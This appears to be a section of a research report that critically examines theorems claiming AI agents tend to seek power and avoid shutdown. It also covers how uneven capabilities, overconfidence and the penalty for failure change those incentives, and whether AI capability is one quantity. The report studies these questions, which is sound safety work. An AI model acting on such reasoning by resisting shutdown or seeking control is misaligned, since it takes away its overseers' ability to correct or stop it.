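The most obvious idealisation in the definition of power is that the agent follows the optimal policy for each goal, whether or not it could ever find that policy. Turner and colleagues point out that, by this measure, anyone who can choose a lottery ticket has the power to win the lottery, because some choice of ticket wins. Similarly, a chair that the robot would never think of trying adds as much to its power as one it sits in every day.

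The agent also knows the rules of its environment perfectly. In a second example from Turner and colleagues, going left leads to a state with two possible endings, and going right leads to a state with three. On the left, half of the actions lead to each ending. On the right, the number of actions has about ten billion digits. One action leads to the first ending, another leads to the second, and all the rest lead to the third. With random rewards and a γ of 1, an agent that knows the rules has a power of 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so its power on the right is only 1/2, and it gains more power by going left. An observer who used the theorem to predict which way this agent would go to gain power would be wrong.

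The discount factor γ describes only what the agent cares about, but the theorems also assume that the agent can act on it. A farsighted agent in the model never forgets what it was doing. A shortsighted robot that does not care about the blue chair switches itself off, as it wished. A robot that badly wants the chair but forgets what it was doing halfway there goes right and may end up standing in the doorway, so it has sought power and gained nothing from it. γ alone cannot represent this difference.

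Turner and colleagues acknowledged that agents in most real tasks can observe only part of the situation, and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They still expected their main conclusions to carry over. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* later extended the theory to agents that are not optimal.

### From avoiding shutdown to seeking control

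The best-developed criticisms of the theorems accept the assumption that the agent is perfectly capable, but dispute the conclusions drawn about its goals. They would therefore apply even if AI systems had no weaknesses. Thorstad examined the theorems in a 2024 working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and makes three objections in his more recent paper.

He calls one of them premise shifting. In his view, the argument for catastrophe depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim about permanently disempowering humanity, whereas the theorems concern whether an agent would resist shutdown. Resistance to shutdown matters a great deal if an agent is already trying to disempower humanity, because it answers the objection that people could simply switch the agent off. But it gives no reason to think that the agent was trying to disempower anyone.

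Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They presented this as an extrapolation, and wrote in the same paper that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek power disempower others. Thorstad adds that power in their sense only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which an agent could want, for example, in order to save the whales.

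He is right that the theorems do not imply catastrophe, but they may still support a more modest conclusion. The counts in the two-room example do not depend on the robot having any plans against humanity, and Bostrom lists self-preservation as a convergent goal in its own right. If the theorems applied to real systems, they would be evidence that agents with ordinary goals tend to avoid being switched off. This would matter because people rely on the off switch to correct ordinary mistakes.

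### Dreamland

Thorstad's next objection is about what counts as a state. Thorstad replaces Off with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of each room. The reasoning that showed most goals favour avoiding shutdown then shows that most goals favour entering Dreamland. Its states could be as harmless as counting one sheep, counting two sheep and so on.

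For a farsighted robot with independent random rewards, Off has a 1 in 3 chance of being better than the right room, which has two chairs, when Off is a single state. If Off is split into ten dream states, the chance rises to 10 in 12. The switched-off robot looks the same from the outside in both cases, since it does nothing.

Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems face an awkward choice. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, which gives engineers an easy way to make AI safe. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep and another, and would value all of Dreamland about as much as being off. He has considerable sympathy for the second answer. But if it is right, we can't predict much about what an agent will do from the number of states, and the argument that agents will avoid shutdown relies on Off being one state among many.

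A defender could reply that the states in the original example are not arbitrary. A machine can do more different things while switched on than while switched off, and the goals people would give it mostly concern those things. This seems a reasonable answer to Dreamland, but it is no longer a counting argument, because it relies on some knowledge of which goals people give to machines.

### Would a different reward have been likely?

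Thorstad's last objection is that rearranged rewards don't affect what a given agent does. The robot with 3 for Off maximises its own rewards, so it shuts down, even though most shuffled versions of those rewards would have sent it through a door. The number of such versions could matter only if slightly different training would easily have given the robot one of them instead.

He doubts this is generally so, and uses himself as the example. He values helping an old lady cross the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give a person who likes robbing old ladies and hates helping them, but he could not easily have turned out that way. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added as options, most rearrangements of the four numbers give a crime the highest value, yet he is no more likely to commit one.

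Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. In a footnote, they accept that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. In their discussion, they note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems don't show it, because the model contains no training process. The count is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about how an agent got its goals, but any knowledge of that process should carry more weight.

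### What if desires were random?

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts the argument's assumption that we don't know what a superintelligent agent would want, and finds that surprisingly little follows from it. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent that always chooses rationally, and gives each complete way the world could turn out a random score for how much she wants it. The scores are independent, share the same average and are as likely to fall above it as below it by any given amount. In a one-off decision, Sia is then exactly as likely to prefer taking over a data centre to leaving it alone as the other way round, and the same is true of any other pair of acts.

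Gallow's result differs from Turner and colleagues' partly because Gallow lets Sia have preferences about how an outcome is reached, as well as about the outcome itself. In the two-room example, the red chair is worth the same however the robot came to sit in it. But if Sia most wants to calculate the digits of pi, she may prefer not to take time off from calculating to turn humanity into computers.

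Her choices are not completely unpredictable, however. Gallow finds three biases:

- Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain outcome gets that outcome's score in full, which may be very high or very low. An act that could lead to many outcomes gets something close to their average, and an average is seldom the best of several options. In Gallow's illustration, with scores that follow a bell curve, the chances of choosing each of three acts are 38%, 33% and 29%.
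- She leans towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom predicted.
- She leans towards acts that give her more choices later, because more of her possible plans begin with those acts.

The last of these resembles Turner and colleagues' result, and in the two-room example it would also favour the right room. Gallow warns against calling it a bias towards power. Joining a chess club gives a person many more choices but very little control over other people. He finds no bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources as such, and thinks some of them may leave more to chance. For example, Sia cannot be sure what she would choose once she had made herself cleverer.

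Plans for gaining power are therefore subject to two opposing biases. There may be more of them, which favours them, but they are less predictable, which counts against them. In reply to an online critic who thought that most random desires would favour taking control early, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger, and asked which probability distribution over desires the critic would prefer. That is a fair question for anyone who says that most goals favour power, but Thorstad's complaint applies to Gallow's own choice as well, since nobody trains an AI system by drawing its desires at random. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may be of little help in predicting behaviour.

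### Turner's change of mind

Alexander Turner, the theorems' lead author, once drew strong conclusions from them. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He estimated about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years, though he didn't base that figure on the theorems alone.

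Two years later, Turner (2024) wrote in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cited both of his papers on the subject. He disputed the theorems' relevance to how companies now build AI, but did not withdraw any of the proofs.

Part of Turner's reason is that the agent in the theorems tries to maximise the reward function, while reward in modern reinforcement learning is a signal that controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. A system rewarded for some behaviour may keep doing it without wanting reward, or anything else that resembles the reward function. In that case, counting reward functions is not the same as counting the goals a trained system might have.

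He also rejects the step from "most possible systems do this" to "training will probably produce a system that does this". He borrows an example from the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, about a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from a limited set of sums. Nearly all the functions that get those sums right give wrong answers to new ones, yet in practice the network learns to add. The example was aimed mainly at a different counting argument, about AI systems that pretend to share their developers' goals, but in the footnote he applies the same criticism to his own theorems.

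The addition example is a good reason not to infer probabilities from a count. It gives no reason to think that training steers systems away from power, and Turner did not claim that training does this. He limited his argument to systems that learn mostly by predicting text and then get light further training from human feedback, and he excluded systems that developers deliberately train as autonomous agents. A commenter asked him about systems that train for a very long time on the results of their actions, until they learn to pursue outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce agency, but he did not think it would lead to disaster by default. The agents that Mollick left to build worlds and write rules for days look more like the systems Turner excluded, although Mollick's trials do not show how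 Anthropic trained them.

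## What remains of the theorems when the agent can fail

Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that most of the reasoning behind the original theorem also applies to agents that do not follow the best policy for their goal. The reasoning requires only that changing an agent's goal can change what the agent does.

### Retargetable agents

Turner and Tadepalli simplify Pac-Man to three endings. A ghost kills the player at once, or the player survives and ends up with an apple or a cherry. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, and an agent that picks the highest value dies in two of them and survives in four. If we start with an assignment in which the agent dies, swapping the values of death and the apple makes it choose the apple, and swapping those of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry. Each assignment that leads to death therefore corresponds to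 two that lead to survival.

A decision process is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging its goal parameters turns every choice of the first set into a choice of the second. If *n* different rearrangements each do this, and no two ever produce the same result, then at least *n* times as many parameter settings favour the second set as favour the first. The proof repeats the Pac-Man pairing *n* times and does not assume that the agent finds the best policy.

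The result covers several ways of choosing badly:

- An anti-rational agent picks the ending it values least. Death has the lowest value in two of the six orders, so this agent also survives in four.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent usually picks the better ending but sometimes slips. It chooses each ending with a probability proportional to e^(value/T), where a higher "temperature" T means more slips. At T = 1, it dies 99.3% of the time if death is worth 10, and survives at least 99.3% of the time otherwise.
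- A satisficer picks at random among the endings that are good enough. With a threshold of 3, it always survives in the two orders where death is worth 0. In the other four it survives half the time, so no order favours death.
- Another agent considers a few randomly chosen options and takes the best of them.
- A quantiliser ranks the options and picks at random from the top fraction.

Even an agent that ignores its values and picks an ending at random qualifies, because two of the three endings involve survival, but an agent that always picks death does not.

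The result covers so many agents that it reveals little about their motives. The random agent usually survives without wanting anything, and the anti-rational agent stays alive to reach the ending it likes least. The instrumental convergence thesis predicts that agents will seek power as a means to their goals, and neither of these agents does that.

These agents choose badly, but they also always reach the ending they chose, which real agents may fail to do. For example, an agent that goes for the cherry and runs into the ghost on the way has made a good choice but failed to carry it out.

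### Outcomes out of reach

Turner and Tadepalli's main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player has to get past deadly traps to collect keys, swords and other items. Suppose the agent's reward depends on what it is holding at the end. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never leaves the first room. However large the reward for the sword outside, the agent never receives it and so cannot learn from it. No choice of rewards will get DQN out of the room, so it is not retargetable to anything outside.

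An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms is retargetable. The agent stays in the first room if the key there is worth more than the sword, and leaves to fetch the sword if we swap their values. Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that explores much more widely, can probably learn to reach more outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli expected better learning algorithms to be more retargetable, and therefore to produce stronger tendencies to seek power. They argued that agents at the time were not dangerous because they could not learn action sequences complex enough to keep themselves switched on against their designers' wishes.

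This treats ability as a single quantity that rises over time. An uneven agent's incentives depend on which outcomes it can reach with its strong skills. Suppose the robot with two rooms and an off switch is farsighted and has independent random rewards between 0 and 1. If it can reach everything, switching off is best for about 24% of reward assignments. If it cannot open the right-hand door, and knows this, the figure rises to 42%. If it also cannot climb the ladder, only one chair is left to compare with Off, and the figure is 50%. A weakness changes the figure only if it removes outcomes, and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears only when almost none are left.

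An agent that writes superb code but cannot persuade anyone is retargetable only among the outcomes it can reach by writing code. Most of those outcomes require access to a computer, so the theorem gives some reason to expect the agent to protect that access, but none to expect it to run for office, because changing its goal would not enable it to win.

Poor foresight can reverse the prediction. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder, which is one of its five moves. An agent that chooses by final outcome will tend to climb down, because most outcomes require it to be alive. An agent that chooses by how much it likes each move, ignoring the consequences, will tend to pick one of the other four moves and die. Turner and Tadepalli consider this second kind of retargetability less worrying and less useful.

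### Goals that training leaves open

The theorems so far allow any rearrangement of the agent's goals, but training rules out many rearrangements. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) works out which ones remain possible after training.

The training-compatible goal set contains all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

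Suppose a trained agent faces a new situation in which it can accept shutdown or carry on, and nothing it can reach from there appeared in its training. The rewards of these new states had no effect on training, so we can rearrange them and the resulting goal will still be in the set. If the agent's goal favours shutdown, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent would collect the shutdown reward only once but the other reward repeatedly, so if it cares enough about the future, the new goal favours carrying on. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown, or three quarters if there are three states.

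Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and call for work on how likely they are to hold:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and no reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

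The second assumption brings back Thorstad's objection that some goals are much more likely than others. He expects many of his criticisms of the original theorem to apply to its extensions. Under the last assumption, the proof does not apply if developers train an agent to accept shutdown, because the shutdown state is then no longer new.

The proof also assumes that the agent follows the best policy for its learned goal in the new situation. It is hard for an uneven agent to satisfy both this assumption and the last one, because training leaves its goals open in situations where it has no experience, and those are also where it has practised its skills least. CoinRun shows that skills can carry over when the intended goal does not, since the agent could still get through the level after the coin moved. But moving a coin is a small change compared with going from writing code to resisting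 an engineer who wants to switch the system off.

### A worked example

In an example invented for this report, an agent can accept shutdown, which has a reward of *r*₀, or continue towards the best of three end states. All four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent knows them. If it continues, it reaches that state with probability *p* and otherwise gets zero.

Let *M* be the highest of the three end-state rewards. Continuing gives an average reward of *pM*, so the agent continues if *r*₀ is less than *pM*. Because *r*₀ is uniform, it does so with probability *pM* for any given *M*. The average value of *M* is 3/4, so continuing is better for 3*p*/4 of reward assignments. When *p* is 1, this share is three quarters, which matches Krakovna and Kramar's figure for three states. When *p* is below 2/3, the share is less than half, and continuing is no longer typical.

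With *n* end states, the share is *np*/(*n* + 1), and the threshold for *p* is (*n* + 1)/(2*n*). The threshold is 0.55 for ten end states and falls toward 1/2 as *n* grows. An agent that fails more often than it succeeds will therefore usually accept shutdown, however many end states there are.

Suppose that success takes *k* steps and the agent gets each step right with probability *q*, so that *p* = *q*^*k*. With three end states and a *q* of 0.95, continuing remains typical for tasks of up to 7 steps. With a *q* of 0.99, the limit is 40 steps. An unlimited number of end states would raise these limits only to 13 and 68. Cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% therefore raises the limit more than adding any number of end states. The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the attempt, but real agents can notice and repair some mistakes.

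The result also depends on what happens when the agent fails. In the example, failure brings zero, the lowest possible reward. Suppose failure instead leads to another state with its own uniform random reward, which the agent also knows. That reward averages 1/2, so the share becomes 3*p*/4 + (1 − *p*)/2, or 1/2 + *p*/4. This is above one half for any positive *p*. An agent that succeeds one time in ten would continue for 52.5% of reward assignments, compared with 7.5% when failure brought zero.

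The table gives the chance of success at which continuing becomes typical, and the longest task that meets it.

| What failure brings | Chance of success needed | Steps at *q* = 0.95 | Steps at *q* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of 1 | About 0.86 | 3 | 15 |
| Zero | 0.67 | 7 | 40 |
| A reward of 1/4 | 0.50 | 13 | 68 |
| Another random reward | Anything above 0 | No limit | No limit |
| The shutdown it tried to avoid | Anything above 0 | No limit | No limit |

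In the last case, the agent loses nothing by trying, so it continues whenever *M* is greater than *r*₀. This is true for three quarters of reward assignments, even if the agent succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. The consequences of failure therefore matter as much as skill. If people respond to a failed attempt to avoid shutdown only by shutting the system down, even a very unskilled system has a reason to try.

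Turner and Tadepalli's theorem does not apply to these cases because it requires the options for continuing to include a copy of the shutdown option. Choosing shutdown has a certain outcome, but no way of continuing does once *p* is below 1, so none can be that copy. The prediction then depends on probabilities and costs, which a count of outcomes leaves out.

### Believed and actual chances

Like Carlsmith's employee who could hack the payment system, the agent decides whether to try based on its estimate of *p*. How often it succeeds depends on the true *p*.

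In current systems, an agent's believed chance of success can be far from its actual chance. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three AI models attempt 100 programming tasks. They then asked a second agent, running on the same model, to review each solution and estimate the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average and had solved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and had solved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and had solved 27%. Suppose an agent in the worked example believed that *p* was 0.73 when it was really 0.35, and that failure gave zero reward. It would continue for 55% of reward assignments, although its true ability would justify this for only 26%, and about two thirds of its attempts would fail.

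The estimates also depended on the prompt. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agents to look for bugs, overconfidence fell by up to 15 percentage points. An agent may therefore have no single stable estimate of its chances of success that an observer could discover.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether such estimates affect decisions. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of solving each one. Every model remained overconfident, even when it could see its earlier failures. But the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, and they did badly mainly because those estimates were too high.

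Experience helped some of the models. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. Its estimates had fallen much less than its acceptance rate, which suggests it had also become more risk-averse. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit.

Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-knowledge limits some current risks from misaligned AI, but that this self-knowledge could improve quickly. In the worked example, better self-knowledge would make an overconfident agent try less often, but an agent that had underestimated a strong skill would try more often and often succeed. The evidence comes from coding tasks and models that newer ones have since overtaken. It does not show whether a model would overestimate or underestimate its chance of avoiding shutdown.

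### Which option gives more power?

The worked example assumes a particular distribution of rewards. Tarsney asks how much we can predict without one. He represents a decision as a tree of choices and chance events, so the model includes the possibility of failure. Each option gives the agent access to a set of prospects, where a prospect is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. Roughly, an option gives the agent more power if its set of prospects is larger.

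Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He assumes very little about what it values: we have no reason to think that it prefers one outcome to another, we cannot rule out any pattern of preferences, and it is not indifferent to everything. He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence, according to how likely such an agent is to choose the option with more power:

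- Weak convergence means that the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the alternative.
- Strict convergence means that the agent is more likely to choose it.
- Absolute convergence means that the agent will choose it with probability 1.

If one option offers every prospect that another does and others too, its attraction is strictly convergent. If it also lets the agent improve on each of the other option's prospects in every direction, its attraction is absolutely convergent, and every such agent will then accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Extra money or computing power might come close to this if it helped with every goal.

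Survival meets the first condition if an agent that keeps running could always do nothing, and so produce the same results as one that was shut down. The agent in the worked example cannot do this, because continuing commits it to an attempt that might fail. If it could continue and still switch itself off later without penalty, continuing would never be worse than accepting shutdown, however unskilled the agent was.

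Most real choices involve trade-offs, so neither option offers all the prospects of the other. Tarsney therefore also compares options after relabelling their outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues did when they exchanged the two rooms. The convergence is weak if one option offers only a relabelled copy of the other's prospects plus some extra prospects. It becomes strict if the agent can improve on the relabelled copy in every direction.

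He proves that no ranking can cover every pair of options and still predict which one such an agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please might value three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, so it gets 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, so it gets 1/3 from the first option and 1/2 from the second. No ranking of the two options by power predicts both agents' choices.

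Uneven agents may often face choices like this. A faster computer might make a coding agent much more likely to finish its software but no more likely to win over a sceptical client. If the agent has to give up the client's goodwill to get the computer, we can't predict its choice without knowing its goals.

The difficulty disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent in his model would prefer any other situation, and most would accept large sacrifices or risks to reach it. Nearly the same holds for near-absolute power. The thesis therefore predicts much more about a system that could soon control almost everything than about one among many rivals, which would have to run great risks for a modest gain in power. Great strength in one skill puts a system in the first group only if that skill can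 bring about almost any outcome.

Tarsney leaves it to future work to calculate how likely an agent would be to seek power if its chance of success were limited and failure carried a penalty. The worked example makes this calculation on a very small scale. Tarsney points out that the hard part is justifying a particular distribution of goals and penalties, which the example does not attempt.

### Power relative to ability

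We can also build an agent's limits into the definition of power. In an appendix to their paper on optimal policies, Turner and colleagues propose measuring power by the best policy the agent knows for each goal, rather than the best that exists. In their example, two of the five possible endings are almost impossible to discover. An agent that knows nothing about the environment and acts at random has a power of 1/2. Its power rises to 3/4 once it can reach the three easy endings, and to 5/6 if it learns how to reach all five, even though it hasn't acquired anything or changed its surroundings.

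Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, go further and argue that what is worth acquiring also depends on ability. For someone who wants to get to work on time, a car is much more useful if they can drive. Levinstein and Rushing distinguish three meanings of "power":

- Resource control is command over things that matter to humanity, including other people's decisions.
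- Goal-robust power is being well placed to achieve a particular goal whatever happens, like a traveller who can afford a taxi if the bus breaks down.
- Goal-agnostic power is being likely, as far as an observer can tell, to achieve whatever goal one turns out to have.

They expect any AI system that pursues distant goals to seek goal-robust power, but are unsure whether this would lead to resource control, which is the dangerous kind of power. They estimate about a 25% chance that an advanced system will seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

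To seek goal-robust power, an agent has to distinguish how the world is from how it wants the world to be, judge the strengths and weaknesses of its own plans, work backwards from a goal to its preconditions, and break those preconditions into smaller ones. The overconfident coding agents lacked the ability to judge their own plans. An agent without this ability may still try to prepare for setbacks, but it will prepare for the wrong ones.

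A weakness can also change how an agent treats people. Levinstein and Rushing suggest that a system without a body might want humans around to trade with, because it would need them for physical work. They also imagine a system that calculates digits of pi and needs a steady supply of computer chips. It might protect the economy that produces the chips instead of seizing the factories. This dependence could keep people safe while it lasted, but it would also give the system a reason to want control over what they do.

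On this view, two agents with the same goal may pursue different subgoals because they have different skills. An agent that wants a large following on social media might become famous, get rich and pay people to follow it, or learn to write cruel and funny posts, depending on what it is good at. The instrumental convergence thesis is meant to yield predictions about agents whose goals are unknown, but for an uneven agent, those predictions also require some knowledge of its strengths and weaknesses.

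## Whether AI capability is one quantity or many

An agent's strengths and weaknesses help to predict its behaviour only if its abilities don't all rise and fall together. If they did, one number would be enough to tell how much of the power-seeking argument applied to it. A system able to plan a theft of computing power, for example, would also be able to carry out the plan and keep what it took. Benchmark scores partly support the idea that capability is a single quantity, because models that do well on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) usually do well on others. But a model can beat its rivals at everything and still be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others.

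### Ladders and centre fielders

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single scale. He objected to a chart in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that places intelligence on a line from small animals to geniuses. He pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla on such a line. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but its other abilities are poor by human standards. Kelly also thought that no mind can be the best at everything, because engineers have to trade one dimension off against another.

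*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepted that intelligence might have many dimensions but argued that comparisons can still be meaningful. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing and hitting, yet every major-league centre fielder is far better at it than the reply's author because they are better at each component. If machine intelligence has many dimensions, machines will overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another.

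The reply is right that the meaning of "smarter" becomes unclear only when each side is better at something. Kelly's separate claim about trade-offs, if true, would mean that nobody could build the all-round agent of the classic power-seeking argument. It also implies that models that score higher on some benchmarks should tend to score lower on others.

### One number for every model

The prediction fails for existing models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models and benchmarks on one scale, using this formula for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

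score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the model's capability.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α_b is a slope. It is high if a small gain in capability raises the score a lot.
- σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100%.

One study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate a single capability number for each model. The researchers knew that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do, but they wanted to see how well the simplest approach would work. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, this approach explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores.

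Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an index of this kind that combines 39 benchmarks. It also reports a principal component analysis, a way to find how few numbers could summarise a table of scores. In a class that has taken ten exams, if pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in history and chemistry, one weighted sum of the ten marks will reproduce most of the differences between pupils. The weighted sum that does this best is the first principal component. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the remaining differences.

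In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounted for about half of the variance in scores. All the benchmarks had positive weights of roughly similar size, so the component amounts to general ability at benchmarks. Epoch AI also calculated rank correlations between pairs of 17 benchmarks, where 1 means that models rank in the same order on both and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a maths test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another maths test.

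A first component that accounts for half the variance may be only limited evidence that AI capability is one quantity. In tests of people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60%, and people still have marked strengths and weaknesses. The share also depends on the number of tests. If every pair of *n* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first component accounts for (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variance. With *r* at 0.5, that is 60% for five tests but 51% for 39. Epoch AI also had to fill gaps in its table with estimates from similar models, which may have made the scores look more orderly than they are.

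### Why the scores rise together

Vocabulary and shoe size are strongly correlated among children aged three to fifteen, because both increase with age. Benchmark scores could be correlated for a similar reason. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Its data on the length of tasks that models can complete cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. When a benchmark covers only models released within a few months of each other, its scores can correlate much less with scores on other benchmarks.

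Differences in model size may make many separate abilities look like one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor in the scores seemed largely to reflect the number of parameters. When Kearns used a statistical model that represented size separately from abilities, that factor disappeared. Larger models may still be better at most things, but the result leaves open whether they improve because one underlying ability grows or because many abilities grow at once.

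Epoch AI describes these possibilities as two worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want every ability. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

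The second principal component in Epoch AI's analysis is a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. It gives positive weights to benchmarks where a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to benchmarks for vision and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding and agents, and the five lowest were all made by OpenAI. Ho and colleagues had already noticed that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a benchmark of software repairs and worse on one that involves images.

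When Epoch AI compared "Claudiness" with random data, it was only borderline statistically significant. A better test would be to check whether scores on a benchmark of some unusual skill correlate with general capability. If models improved at a skill that no developer had trained, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which skills are unusual for a model.

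This difference affects whether the abilities that the power-seeking argument requires would arrive together. In the deep world, a system that becomes much better at mathematics should also become better at seeing what it could do with more power and at planning how to get it. In the contingent world, it gets those abilities only if someone trains for them. Commercial demand could still lead developers to do much of that training, even though nobody pays for a model that can defend stolen servers against their owners. Many companies would pay for one that can keep their own servers running for months, which takes much of the same skill. Epoch AI doubts that anything in principle prevents developers from training for everything at once, provided that investment continues.

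### A general factor in decline?

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) asked whether the general factor in AI performance has changed over time. The "G" comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen had scores on all five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. For those 19 models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. It still accounted for 77% after Krakauer removed the part of each score that the release date could predict, so improvement over time does not fully explain why models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

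The share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers beginning to specialise, after a period when they were all building larger versions of much the same thing. Another possibility is that models had less room to differ in general ability. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and as models bunch near the top of a scale, small differences in particular skills make up more of the variance. Krakauer also reports a drop to 64% in the most recent period, on four of the benchmarks, but this is based on only four models. A second factor did not pass a statistical test in any of the analyses.

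Krakauer concluded that gains in one capability come at the expense of another, as Kelly expected, but the average correlation he found is about what his method would produce without any trade-off. After he subtracted the general component from the 19 models' scores, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations, and the average was −0.24. When five tests have nearly equal weights in that component, as these do, what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. A high remaining score on one test must therefore be offset by low ones on others, which by itself makes the average correlation about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition maths correlated with graduate science, and arithmetic with programming, so there may be clusters of skills beneath the general factor.

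### Better than other models, uneven beside people

None of these correlations shows whether a model's capabilities are even. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on a knowledge test, and 10%, 20% and 30% on a memory test. The correlation between the tests is perfect, and one component explains all the variance. But if people average 50% on the knowledge test and 90% on the memory test, every model is at least 20 points above people on knowledge and at least 60 points below them on memory, and the best model is as uneven as the worst.

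Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that a general factor describes a population. It reflects how the members of a group differ from each other, so it cannot measure how general any one of them is. They propose to call an agent fully general if it can do every kind of task up to some level of difficulty. In their illustration, two agents get the same average score on six tasks. The first gets something right on every task, but it gets every question in one subject wrong, however easy. The second fails two tasks completely, but it fails only where the questions are hard. The second is therefore more general, although the first seems more even because it has some success on every task.

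The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who build capability profiles for AI models, also point out that if all the models of a generation have some ability, or all of them lack it, no analysis of the differences between them will reveal it. They think this helps to explain why different studies have found one, two or three underlying factors in language models. It is also a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know which steps of the power-seeking argument a system can manage, because a weakness shared by every current model could block the argument for all of them without showing up in the correlations.

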